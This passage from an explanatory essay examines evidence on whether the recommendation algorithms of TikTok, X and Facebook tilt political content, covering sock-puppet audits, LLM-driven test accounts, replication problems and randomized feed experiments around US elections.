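The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. In a sample of 200,000 users, half of whom were eligible for the boost, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the boosted group than in the comparison group, and total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks after the boost ended, late-night use was still 3.6% higher. The boost changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos the platform recommends to an average user each day.

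Luo and colleagues think the platform had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. The campaign showed them a celebrity, they watched, and the system then recommended more entertainment. Two findings support this explanation. Recommendations shifted towards the kinds of video that celebrity fans already tended to see, such as games and anime, and the campaign had no effect on live streams, which the video recommender does not control. The researchers could not completely rule out that the celebrities had made people like the app more.

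The campaign had nothing to do with politics, but it slightly changed how much news people saw. Over the following eight weeks, the share of recommendations that went to current affairs fell by about 1.3% in relative terms, and the share that went to civic news fell by about 0.9%. The number of news videos recommended still rose slightly because people were using the app more. An auditor could therefore truthfully report a fall in news, measured by share, or a rise, measured by number of videos.

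A temporary boost for voting reminders or official election information might leave similar traces. An auditor who recorded feeds two months after the boost ended could find a shift but no rule in the current code that explains it. Corrections may also take time to work, because after a platform changes the weight it gives to replies, its prediction model has still been trained on how people behaved under the old weight.

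### Is the weight on replies a political choice?

Calling a tilt a by-product can sound like an excuse, because people at the company decided to rank by engagement and to count a reply as ten likes. Facebook had concluded by 2020 that its weight on reshares was boosting harmful posts, and Bier says that X's team knew what angry replies were doing. On this view, a company that keeps such a weight has chosen its political effects as well as its commercial ones.

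Companies can reply that they need something to measure. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, a general aim such as keeping users entertained is too vague for a system to use in choosing the next post, so platforms need a more concrete signal. Engagement data is plentiful and easy to count, while few users answer surveys.

This explains why platforms use engagement, but not why they need to reward angry replies so heavily. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop at which 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms already predict survey answers, and that using these predictions in ranking can help keep users. They also cite an experiment in which demoting hostile posts on Twitter did not reduce how much people liked and shared. A less provocative feed may therefore cost platforms little money.

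A better defence is that a company can foresee more anger without foreseeing which party will gain. In the worked example, the direction of the tilt depended entirely on whose supporters replied more to opponents, and it could reverse as users joined and left. Even after studying the feeds, Epstein did not know why Democrats were worse affected. The alternatives have political effects too. Ranking by stated preference removed posts from the other side, and setting the reply weight to zero left each party's supporters with almost only their own side's posts.

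The objection rebuts a company's claim that nobody is responsible for the tilt, but it does not show that the steering is deliberate. Not knowing the direction of the tilt excuses a company only until someone measures it, and the company can do that in an ordinary A/B test before launching a new weight. X's team evidently measured ragebait, but in the post that 404 Media quoted, Bier did not mention whether the team had ever measured the effect on each party.

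## Test accounts and the audit of TikTok in the 2024 US election

Outsiders cannot make a platform test how its ranking affects each party, but they can open accounts, give some a history that looks Democratic and others one that looks Republican, and record what the platform shows each group. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) did this for the last six months of the presidential campaign. Accounts that had watched Republican videos then received more content favouring their own side, and fewer attacks on it, than accounts that had watched Democratic videos.

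### Building the accounts

Two test accounts can be compared fairly only if they differ in nothing but their political history. TikTok can locate a phone from its GPS and internet address, and files left on a phone could link a new account to an old one. Ibrahim and colleagues at New York University Abu Dhabi therefore gave every account its own Samsung phone. They set the GPS to a county in New York, Texas or Georgia, routed the phone's traffic through a server they controlled, and only then installed TikTok. A week later they factory-reset the phone and started again with a new account. They ran 21 accounts a week: nine with a Democratic history, nine with a Republican one, and three, all in Georgia, with none. The accounts' invented owners were all between 22 and 24 years old.

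In the next step, called seeding, the account watches chosen content so that the system infers an interest or a political leaning. The team collected 54 channels that posted mainly about politics and consistently took one side. They paired Democratic channels with Republican ones that had similar numbers of followers and likes, and kept the ten closest pairs, replacing two of them when channels disappeared during the study. Each seeded account watched up to 50 recent videos from each of eight channels (at most 400 in total), spending a minute on each video. The team then left the phone idle for a day.

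For the next six days, the account scrolled through its For You feed at ten videos an hour, watching each for up to ten seconds. Every account followed the same rule, so differences between feeds cannot come from accounts selecting videos differently. But passive scrolling still gives TikTok some information, because ten seconds covers all of a very short clip and only a fraction of a long one.

In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, Yan and Wu (2026) found that accounts that only watched partisan videos did not get meaningfully partisan feeds. They then had the accounts search for partisan channels by name first, and 17 of 20 ended up with feeds that leaned the intended way. Ibrahim and colleagues seeded their accounts much more heavily, and this seems to have worked, because both seeded groups received more content favouring their own side than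 the unseeded accounts did.

Political videos rose sharply right after seeding, then became less common as the accounts kept scrolling, but stayed above the level of the unseeded accounts. Similarly, according to Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026), computer scientists at Northwestern University found that TikTok's feed responds to a user's feedback but gradually reverts unless the user keeps repeating it.

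To compare accounts over the same stretch of scrolling, Ibrahim and colleagues matched each Democratic account with a Republican one from the same state and week and counted only as many videos as the shorter run contained. If one run had 600 videos and the other 450, they used the first 450 from each. They dropped pairs in which either run had fewer than 150 videos. They had planned a minimum of 500 but overestimated how many videos an account would get through in a week.

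Of 567 runs, 323 met the standard. TikTok suspended some accounts as bots, and some phones lost their internet connection, including all those in Texas for a period in late July and August when nobody was available to fix them. Losing 43% of the runs could bias the result if TikTok suspended one side's accounts more often than the other's, although the matching by state and week limits this bias.

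### What TikTok showed them

Between 30 April and 11 November 2024, the accounts received 284,093 recommendations, covering 176,252 different videos. Three language models read the transcript of each video that had one and voted on whether the video was political and whether it supported or attacked a party. A video counts as co-partisan if it supports the account's own party or attacks the other, and as cross-partisan if it supports the other party or attacks the account's own.

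Co-partisan content was about 11.5% more common in the feeds of Republican-seeded accounts than in those of Democratic-seeded accounts (the paper's results section gives 11.8%), while cross-partisan content was about 7.5% more common in the Democratic-seeded feeds. The co-partisan gap was statistically significant in all three states.

Both figures are best read as percentage points of the political videos. An invented pair of feeds can illustrate them. Of every 100 political videos, the Republican account gets 80 for its own side, 8 for the other side and 12 neutral ones, while the Democratic account gets 68.5, 15.5 and 16. The first feed leans towards its own side by 72 points and the second by 53. The difference of 19 points, or 0.19, is close to the reported overall skew of about 0.2. Both accounts still see mostly their own side, so the skew measures how much more one-sided the Republican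 feed is and does not mean that TikTok showed mostly Republican content to everyone.

Nearly all of the cross-partisan gap came from attacks. Anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of the partisan videos that TikTok recommended to Democratic accounts, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8% of those it recommended to Republican accounts. Praise for the other party was rare in both groups, at 2.9% and 2.3%. As the paper charts them, all four figures are shares of partisan videos, meaning those that supported or attacked a party. They exclude neutral political videos and non-political videos, so attacks on Democrats made up less than 14.2% of a Democratic account's whole feed.

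The number of videos involved may have been small. For *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok* (2026), Ge, Gautam and colleagues ran about 200 test accounts around the same election. Even accounts that engaged only with news and politics received an average of 1.60 political videos and fewer than 0.30 news videos per browsing session. If the accounts in the two studies were similar, a Democratic account would have received a video attacking its own side no more than about once every four sessions. Such exposure could still add up across millions of users.

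Both groups' feeds became more partisan as the election approached, while the gap between them stayed roughly constant. The skew was concentrated among Republican channels with large audiences and on certain subjects. The cross-partisan videos shown to Democratic accounts clustered around immigration, crime and foreign policy, while those shown to Republican accounts clustered around abortion.

The team also surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users about how their feeds had changed since March 2024. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report an increase in content from their own side, which is consistent with the audit. But that period included Donald Trump's victory, and his supporters might have noticed more cheerful political videos on any platform that winter.

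### What the labels can miss

The political results are based only on videos with transcripts, which were 22.8% of the unique videos and 26.2% of all recommendations. To check whether the other videos differed, three political science students coded a random sample of 2,000 videos without transcripts from each side's recommendations. A smaller share of these videos were political, but the political ones divided between the parties in much the same way. This makes it unlikely that missing transcripts produced the skew.

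A transcript also leaves out the picture and the tone of voice. If someone replays a politician's speech under a mocking caption, the language models process only the speech. Both sides make such videos, so it is hard to predict which way the errors would bias the result.

The categories are a more serious problem. The researchers count every anti-Democratic video as Republican-aligned. But in 2024 some of the fiercest criticism of Joe Biden came from his left, especially over the war in Gaza, and a video making that criticism would count as cross-partisan when TikTok showed it to a Democratic account. Foreign policy was one of the subjects on which Democratic accounts saw the most cross-partisan content. If many of those videos came from the left, part of the measured Republican skew would reflect disagreement within the left rather than support for Republicans.

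### Predicting the skew from public engagement

One possible explanation is that Republican videos were more popular and that TikTok shows people what is popular. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this by modelling what the feeds would have contained if recommendations had depended only on public engagement.

Each model uses one measure of engagement, such as likes. For a given week, it starts with all the videos the test accounts had seen so far and rescales the measure to run from 0 to 1. It then draws as many videos as an account saw in a week, with the chance of drawing each video proportional to its value:

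pᵢ = mᵢ / Σⱼ mⱼ

Here mᵢ is the rescaled measure for video i, and the sum runs over all videos in the pool. A video with a value of 0.8 is four times as likely to be drawn as one with 0.2. The researchers calculated the political balance of the videos drawn, repeated the draw 100 times, and compared the average with the real feeds.

They did this for a video's plays, likes, comments and shares, and for its channel's followers, total likes, number of videos and verified status. They added three blends of these measures and two ratios, which compared likes and comments with how often TikTok had apparently recommended the video. They used three versions of each of the 13 measures, one that ignored a video's age and two that favoured recent videos. This gives 39 models, as in the paper's methods section, but the main text gives the total as 48.

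None of the models predicted a skew close to the observed value of about 0.2, and many predicted a lean towards the Democrats. Democratic videos were more popular on most measures. The researchers calculated that, on the blend of measures where Republican videos had their largest lead, that lead would have to be 9.4 times as large to explain the skew.

This is good evidence against the simple popularity explanation, but what popularity leaves unexplained does not show that TikTok had a political rule. The platform ranks videos for each account using its predictions for that user, which draw on private data such as how long similar people watched, rather than public totals such as like counts.

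Suppose an anti-Democratic video and an anti-Republican video have 10,000 likes each, but 60% of regular viewers of Democratic channels finish the first, while only 30% of regular viewers of Republican channels finish the second. Every model based on likes gives the two videos the same chance of being recommended. A system that ranks by predicted viewing time will show the Democratic account more attacks on Democrats than it shows the Republican account attacks on Republicans, even though party is not part of its formula. This would be by-product steering, like the tilt that a heavy weight on replies can cause.

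Ibrahim and colleagues used comments to test whether Democrats were more drawn to opposing videos. If they were, Democratic comments should be more common under Republican videos than Republican comments under Democratic ones. In a sample of 500 comments, they found the opposite, 8.5% against 12.9%, though the difference was not statistically significant. The test is useful, but most people who watch an infuriating video probably never comment on it. Viewing time would be far more informative, but TikTok does not publish it.

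The figure of 9.4 has the same limitation. It compares the skew with the engagement gaps that outsiders can see, but the gap in viewing time could be much larger or run in the other direction. The models also draw from videos that TikTok had already recommended to the test accounts, so they cannot show whether one party's videos were more likely to enter the candidate pool.

All the accounts behaved in the same way, which rules out the explanation that the Republican accounts had picked more one-sided videos for themselves. But the system's predictions for a new account come mostly from the habits of real people with similar histories. Those habits may well differ between the parties, and that could still explain the difference in what the accounts were shown.

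### Unequal seeds and week-old accounts

The two sets of seed channels had audiences of similar size, but eight of the twelve Democratic channels belonged to people who held public office, while the Republican ones more often belonged to independent creators. TikTok may group users partly by the sort of channel they watch. It might treat someone who watches senators as a news follower and show them clips from both parties, but treat someone who watches an influencer as a fan and show them mostly more of the same. If so, the audit would have measured a difference between politicians and influencers as well as one between the parties.

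The seed videos also differed slightly in tone, though the difference was not statistically significant. The Republican set contained more attacks on Democrats than praise for Republicans, while the Democratic set was fairly balanced between attacks and praise. But the two sets had similar shares of videos about the election, and about 60% of the comments under each set agreed with the video.

It would have been hard to match the test accounts much more closely, because the parties' presence on TikTok is unequal. An earlier version of the study, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025), identified 56 channels aligned with the Democrats and 75 with the Republicans. The largest Democratic channels were mostly politicians, talk shows and news outlets, while the largest Republican ones included more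 independent influencers. Seeding both groups only with politicians would have made the accounts more comparable, but the Republican accounts would have been less like real Republican users.

The results also cover only an account's first week. A recommender has very little data on a new user, so it may rely more on what is generally popular, and the skew could grow or shrink as it collects more. The team had hoped to continue collecting data after the election, but had to stop because TikTok stepped up its bot detection after 11 November.

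The audit is strong evidence of a skew in what two kinds of new account were shown, weaker evidence about what caused it, and no evidence about what anyone at TikTok intended. The researchers wrote that their data could not separate algorithmic rules from the supply of videos or other factors. Their essay about the project, *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, adds that the findings do not show that TikTok "deliberately put its thumb on the scale". The Guardian's *TikTok’s algorithm favored Republican content in 2024 US elections* went further than the researchers, saying that the algorithm had "systematically prioritized" pro-Republican content.

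According to the essay, an audit of YouTube that the same team published in 2023 found a left-leaning skew in the United States. This makes it hard to dismiss the TikTok result by saying that the researchers or their methods always find a Republican lean. But an earlier study, which followed real users' recommendations in 2020, found that YouTube nudged everyone somewhat to the right. Two careful audits of the same platform can reach opposite results if they use different accounts, years and baselines.

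### Accounts run by AI agents

Scripted accounts are easy to compare but do not behave much like people. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* describes an audit of X that used a language model, GPT-4o, to choose each account's actions. The researchers wrote 14 personas, each with an age, a home city, an education and a political type taken from survey research, and ran 80 accounts for each, 1,120 in all. From 5 to 28 November 2024, they used the model to choose, based on the account's persona, whether to like each post in the feed, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

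Every account browsed both the ranked For You feed and the chronological Following feed. Right-leaning posts made up 14.9% of the Following feed and were 23.3% more common in For You, making up about 18.4% of it. Left-leaning posts made up 6.5% of the Following feed and were not significantly more or less common in For You overall, though they were 17% less common there for right-leaning accounts. Toxic posts were 80% more common in For You for left-leaning accounts, with no significant increase for right-leaning accounts.

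The comparison measures the effect of switching feeds, which the researchers note includes both the larger pool of posts in For You and the ranking. The accounts chose whom to follow from X's suggestions page, so X's recommendations had already influenced the baseline, the Following feed. Right-leaning posts outnumbered left-leaning ones there by more than two to one, even though the personas covered the whole political range. If X's suggestions leaned right, the study would understate the total effect of its recommendations.

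The design can also separate who a user appears to be from what the user does, which ordinary audits tend to mix up. The researchers define the effect of a profile detail as:

Δ = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

Y is an outcome such as the share of right-leaning posts, and E is its average. The account's behaviour, π, stays the same, while s₀ and s₁ are two versions of its profile, such as one with a birth date that makes the user 25 and one that makes the user 55. Ibrahim and colleagues instead gave accounts similar profiles and varied what the accounts watched.

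On average, changing an account's apparent age, gender or location made little difference. For individual personas, 26 of 252 comparisons were statistically significant, about twice as many as expected by chance, and the effects went in different directions. X may therefore treat a detail like age differently for different kinds of user, but the researchers call this part of the study exploratory because it used only 20 accounts for each version of a persona.

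A language model's own tendencies can also skew the results. If GPT-4o, when simulating a conservative, likes more political posts than real conservatives do, X's recommendations will reflect that exaggeration. This matters less for the profile experiment than for the figures on right-leaning and toxic posts, because the experiment has the same exaggeration on both sides of its comparison.

### More recent audits

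In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) studied TikTok a year later and found no Republican advantage. They also used a language model to control their accounts, which watched, liked and bookmarked every video that matched their assigned views. In September 2025, accounts seeded with left-wing or right-wing American politics received similar amounts of content from their own side and only occasional videos from the other. In January 2026, the researchers ran four accounts that engaged equally with both sides. These accounts received far more left-leaning than right-leaning videos, and the left-leaning share of partisan videos rose from roughly 85% to 90% over the run.

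The two audits do not contradict each other. TikTok may have changed between them, and the news had changed too. Trump was president by the time of the later audit, and opposition to a government can generate a lot of videos. The accounts also behaved differently. Those in the later audit kept engaging with videos that matched their political leaning, while those run by Ibrahim and colleagues watched every video for the same length of time. Continued engagement may have obscured a difference that was visible in more passive accounts. The result for mixed accounts would be interesting if it were replicated, but four accounts are too few to show much about TikTok in general.

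The same study suggests that a video's topic affects how much TikTok recommends it at least as much as its political side does. In accounts that were seeded with a single controversial topic and also watched any cooking videos they came across, American politics settled at about 60 to 80% of the feed, while videos about vaccines and climate change nearly disappeared. In accounts also seeded with cooking, cooking videos crowded out even politics. An auditor who looked only at climate change might therefore conclude that TikTok suppresses controversial topics, while one who looked only at American politics might conclude that TikTok promotes them.

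Ranking can also affect the comments beneath a video, an effect that an audit of the feed alone would miss. Yan and Wu compared the comments that TikTok showed to left-leaning and right-leaning accounts under 65 politically neutral videos. The comments were almost the same, but their order differed considerably for a quarter of the videos.

For a University of Padua thesis, *Comparing Algorithmic Curation Across Social Media Platforms Using Sock Puppet Agents*, Caki (2026) ran the same left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral personas on X, Bluesky and Truth Social. The accounts collected 350,327 posts between December 2025 and May 2026. For an account that gave no signal of its interests, 20.7% of the feed was political on X, 35.5% on Bluesky and 78.5% on Truth Social. Truth Social's feed leaned right for every persona, while Bluesky's leaned left and barely changed with the persona. X's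 feed started somewhat right of centre but changed the most, moving by more than one category on the study's political scale for a left-leaning account.

These differences are too large to come from seeding, but they may have little to do with ranking. Truth Social is Trump's own platform, and most people who post there presumably support him, so even a random selection of posts would lean right. Caki considers the results consistent with people choosing platforms that suit their views.

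A much smaller audit covered Romania's 2025 presidential election, a repeat of the 2024 election that the Constitutional Court had annulled over alleged foreign interference on social media. EDRi's *How recommender algorithms threaten election integrity* (2026) describes how the Romanian digital rights group ApTI monitored Facebook, Instagram and TikTok using four new accounts on factory-reset phones. Three adult accounts followed only the candidates, and one account registered to a minor followed only educational and gaming content.

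The adult accounts saw about as much political content from personal accounts they did not follow as from the candidates themselves. Political content did not decrease during the legal silence period before the vote, when campaigning is banned, and 80% of the posts in the minor's TikTok feed in that period were political. ApTI concludes that the platforms overrode users' preferences. That describes the minor's feed fairly, but the adult feeds less so, since someone who follows only presidential candidates has shown a strong interest in politics. The study used four accounts and no matched pairs, so it can document what TikTok showed one supposed teenager, but not how common this was or whether it helped any candidate.

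### Whether an audit can be repeated

If two research teams get different results from TikTok, the platform may have changed, or one of the teams may have made a mistake. Researchers usually repeat the earlier study to find out which. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, tried to repeat two well-known audits of what makes TikTok personalise a feed, which took them about nine person-months.

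One study's published code was missing essential parts, and the link to the other study's code was broken. The papers left out details such as how long an account should watch a video. TikTok had also changed, and about one video in four was now an advertisement and one in twenty was a livestream. The structure of its web pages changed several times during the project, which broke the software. TikTok banned five accounts during the study and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers gave up.

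When they finally ran the experiments in January and February 2025, several of the original findings had changed.

| Question | Earlier audits | Mosnar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Which action changed the feed most? | Following a creator | Watching a video |
| Did watching beyond 75% of a video's length matter much? | No | Yes, especially at four times its length |
| How similar were the feeds of accounts that behaved identically? | 35% | 10% |
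| What share of videos matched the account's interests? | 30–50% | About 36% |

Some of these differences may come from TikTok and others from flaws in the earlier work. In one of the original designs, accounts watched a smaller share of the length of videos they were supposed to like than of videos they were supposed to ignore. The choice of similarity measure also affected the results. With a strict measure of how many hashtags two videos shared, feeds in the United States looked ten times as similar to each other as to feeds in other countries. With a looser measure, they looked about 80–90% similar to each other and about 65% similar to feeds in other countries.

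Two accounts with the same history can get very different videos by chance, so a difference between one Democratic and one Republican account is almost no evidence of political steering. Researchers need many accounts on each side to separate political effects from chance. The American study, with 323 runs, is stronger in this respect than the one in Romania, which used four phones.

Mosnar and colleagues also used their rights under European privacy law to request the data TikTok held on their accounts. The viewing history was nearly complete, but most of the likes and follows were missing. The same happened to ordinary users of TikTok's website, while likes and follows made in the mobile app appeared as expected. Audits that relied on the website may therefore have tested signals that never reached the recommender. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) reports that most earlier TikTok audits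 used the website. The likes and bookmarks in the later study by Pecher and colleagues may have had the same problem, in which case the recommender responded mainly to watching and searching. Ibrahim and colleagues used the app and relied only on watching, so their audit does not have this problem.

Better documentation would solve only part of the problem. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) promises to publish its code with full instructions, but warns that updates to TikTok might stop the code from working. Mosnar and colleagues recommend continuous audits that repeat the same measurements over months or years, so that a change in the results is easier to trace to a change in the platform.

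Ibrahim and colleagues repeated their experiment with new accounts every week for 27 weeks, so the result does not depend on a few unusual days. They also published their dataset of political videos, which other researchers could relabel, for example to distinguish left-wing from right-wing attacks on Democrats. But researchers can no longer seed a new account to see what TikTok would have shown it in October 2024.

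## Real users' feeds and the experiment on X

A week-old test account that watches every video for ten seconds may get a very different feed from someone who has used a service for years. Some researchers therefore study real users. They collect two feeds from the same person or randomly assign people to one of two feeds, and the main study of X did both.

### Paired feeds and random assignment

In a paired-feed study, researchers record a person's ranked and chronological feeds at the same moment. The person's interests, the accounts they follow and the day's news are the same for both, so none of these can explain a difference. The comparison shows what the system promotes and demotes for that person. Milli and colleagues used this design to study hostile tweets. They point out that it does not fully separate the system's influence from the user's own preferences, because someone may prefer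 the most emotional posts from the accounts they follow but have no way to ask for only those.

Paired feeds also can't show how the posts affect their readers. Comparing people who use the ranked feed with people who avoid it wouldn't show this either, since their opinions may have differed to begin with. Random assignment avoids this problem because large groups chosen by chance start out alike on average.

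*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023. The researchers recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month through the polling company YouGov and asked which feed they normally used. Most (76%) used the ranked For You feed, which is X's default, and the other 24% used the chronological Following feed. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed the final survey. The researchers did not need X's cooperation because users could already choose between the feeds.

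They were in effect running two experiments. They could measure what happens when people used to the Following feed switch the ranking on, and when people used to For You switch it off.

### What X promoted in 2023

Participants could earn a little more by running a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. At the start of the study 784 people ran it, and at the end 599 did. A language model labelled each post by its political leaning and the type of account it came from.

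| Kind of post | Share of chronological feed | Share of ranked feed | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% | +2.9 points |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% | +1.0 point |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% | −15.5 points |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% | +5.9 points |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% | +9.1 points |

The estimates compare each user's feeds with each other, so they differ slightly from a simple subtraction of the averages.

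Compared with a chronological feed, the ranking made conservative posts about 20% more common and liberal posts about 3% more common. Liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones in both feeds, probably because 46% of the participants were Democrats and only 21% were Republicans. With ranking, the conservative share of political posts rose from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents.

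The largest change in the table is the loss of news, but a rule against news, applied equally to both sides, would account for only a small part of the tilt. Posts from liberal news outlets fell from 8.5% of the feed to 3.7%, and posts from conservative ones fell from 3.2% to 1.3%. Each side lost more than half of its news posts, but the liberal side had more of them to begin with. The conservative share of political posts rose from 31% to 34%, and it would still have risen from about 33% to 35% with the news outlets' posts excluded, assuming that the study's liberal and conservative totals include those posts.

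Posts in the ranked feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. A few viral posts raise both averages, and the median post had 933 likes in the ranked feed and 40 in the chronological one. We would expect this gap if X ranked posts by engagement, but it is weaker evidence of that than it seems, because a chronological feed shows the newest posts, which have had little time to collect likes, and X's promotion itself brings posts more likes.

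The extension sample is small and consists of volunteers willing to install research software on a desktop computer. Comparing two feeds from the same person is fair for these volunteers, but people who read X only on a phone may see a different mix of posts.

### What seven weeks of the ranked feed did

Gauthier and colleagues found that users they moved from the chronological feed to For You became more conservative on several current issues than those they left on the chronological feed. The users they moved were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration, inflation and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. On an index of all the questions about policy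 and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21).

The ranked feed did not measurably change which party people identified with or how warmly they felt towards each party. The shift in opinions seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, although the researchers say the sample is too small to test such differences reliably.

Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect. Among people who had been using For You, moving to the chronological feed had no estimated political effect larger than 0.04 standard deviations.

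The estimated effect of switching the algorithmic feed on is less certain than the full sample of 4,965 would suggest, because it comes only from the roughly 1,200 people who started on the chronological feed. The null result for switching it off comes from the other 3,800 or so, so it is more precise.

The researchers also had to rely on most participants' own reports of which feed they had used. About 85% said they had used the assigned feed always or most of the time. The extension recorded 89% on the correct feed, but only among people who installed it and while they were running it. Lapses would have made the two groups' experiences more alike, so the study probably understates the effect of the ranked feed.

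### Why switching off changed so little

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain the result. Of the participants, 2,387 let the researchers look up whom they followed on X. Among those who had started on the chronological feed, the people moved to For You were 3.7 points more likely to follow a conservative account by the end. Most of the increase was in follows of conservative activists, and the number of liberal accounts people followed did not change significantly. Those who switched the ranking off kept following the same accounts, so they would still have received posts, in chronological order, from activists they had found through For You.

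The new follows also changed the chronological feed. At the end of the study, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher for people who had been moved to For You than for people who had stayed on the chronological feed. This is about three times the 2.9 points that the ranking added directly. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2.6 to 15.5 points, and it may rest on only about 150 people, if a quarter of those who ran the extension at the end had started on the chronological feed. But if it is roughly right, comparing the paired feeds of long-standing For You users understates the system's total influence, because earlier recommendations have already changed the chronological feed used as the baseline.

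Another explanation is that the two groups were different kinds of people. Someone who turns off X's default feed may want more control and react more strongly to unfamiliar posts. People on the chronological feed were slightly older, more likely to have a degree and more likely to use X for news. The researchers got similar results after reweighting the sample to even out such differences, but they could not rule out differences in personality. They also did not assign anyone to follow activists, so they cannot tell how much of the change in opinion came from the new follows rather than the other posts in For You.

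### The Meta study of 2020

If the explanation based on followed accounts is right, it also helps explain the best-known earlier experiment, which tested only switching the algorithmic feed off. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, political content on Facebook rose by 15.2% and content from untrustworthy sources by 68.8%, while uncivil posts fell by 43%. People also spent less time on the platforms, but their polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

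Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee, objected at the time that the experiment had come too late. She argued that many users had already joined enormous groups, which would have filled even a chronological feed with problematic posts (Stars and Stripes, 2023). Gauthier and colleagues later proposed much the same mechanism for X.

The two experiments conflict less than their headline results suggest. Neither found that switching off the algorithmic feed had a political effect, or that feelings about the opposing party changed. The opinions that changed on X were about particular issues and events. The Meta experiments may also have been too small and too short to tell us much about polarisation. Cunningham (2023) estimated their effect on polarisation at less than 0.03 standard deviations, whereas polarisation nationwide had grown by 1.1. Social media could have contributed substantially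 to that growth over the years without having a detectable effect within a few weeks.

A more serious dispute concerns the emergency changes that Meta made to Facebook's ranking during the study. According to the letter *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Meta made 63 such changes, including some meant to reduce the spread of untrustworthy news, and they altered the ordinary ranked feed that the experiment used as its comparison. The letter also reports that, in separate data from Meta, untrustworthy sources' share of news views dropped by about 24% after election day.

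Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the whole 24% drop came from the emergency changes and applied throughout the study, the ordinary ranked feed would have contained about 22% less than the chronological one, roughly half the reported reduction. This calculation is crude, because the two datasets define untrustworthy content differently and the changes covered only part of the study. The letter shows that the null result describes an unusual version of Facebook, but it contains no new evidence about attitudes, so it doesn't show that the normal version would have changed them.

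Meta said it had been forthcoming about the changes. Courthouse News quotes Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, as saying that Facebook had announced them publicly but the researchers had not discussed them widely. Meta had paid for the research, and it supplied 12 of the paper's authors, according to University College Dublin. It had no right to approve the findings, and could reject a proposed design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. But the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?* reports Wagner as saying that Meta's researchers had expected the feed experiments to show little and had pushed to finish those papers first. A company can influence what the public learns by pushing for some papers to be finished before others, even if it doesn't alter any results.

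Gauthier and colleagues avoided that problem by working independently of X, but they could not tell whether X changed its ranking during the seven-week experiment.

### What the tilt on X reveals about its objective

The X experiment is good evidence that the ranked feed contained more conservative posts than a chronological feed would have, and fairly good evidence that the feed changed some opinions. It is much weaker evidence about why X promoted those posts, because switching from Following to For You changes the candidate pool, the scores, the late multipliers and the filters at once. The figures in the table could result from a scoring bonus for conservative posts or from a formula with no political term.

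Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, favours the second explanation. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), he says X promotes highly engaging political content, which in this setting happened to be more conservative. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Testing it would require comparing conservative and liberal posts for which X predicted the same engagement from the same user, and only X has those predictions.

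Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, tried a rougher version of this test on the paired feeds that Milli and colleagues had collected in February 2023. Right-leaning accounts gained exposure in the ranked feed, even among Democrats, who saw about twice as many of them as their own follows would predict. But these accounts had no advantage over politically neutral ones once the researchers adjusted for other differences, including how often accounts posted tweets that stirred up conflict, whether they were verified, and whether Elon Musk had recently replied to or retweeted them. The researchers conclude that right-leaning accounts probably gained exposure because of their behaviour and Musk's attention, not their politics as such.

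The results are less reassuring than that conclusion, because left-leaning accounts still lost exposure relative to neutral ones after the same adjustments, so part of the gap between left and right remained. Adjusting for Musk's attention may also remove part of what an auditor is looking for. He had interacted with 99 of the right-leaning accounts in the analysis, about twice the number expected by chance, and with 28 of the left-leaning ones, about half the number expected. If the system rewarded accounts that its owner replied to, this may have been one of the ways the tilt arose. That reward could still be a by-product of a general rule that promotes anyone who gets a reply from a very popular account.

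An earlier study makes it harder to blame the tilt on Musk. In 2016, when Twitter introduced its ranked feed, it kept a random 1% of users on the chronological one. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared these users with a sample who had the ranked feed, more than two years before Musk bought the company. They measured amplification as:

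A = (r₁ / n₁) ÷ (r₀ / n₀) − 1

Here r₁ is the number of people in the ranked group who saw at least one tweet from a given party's legislators, and n₁ is the size of that group. The symbols r₀ and n₀ are the same figures for the chronological group. If 30% of the ranked group and 20% of the chronological group saw at least one of these tweets, the party's amplification is 50%.

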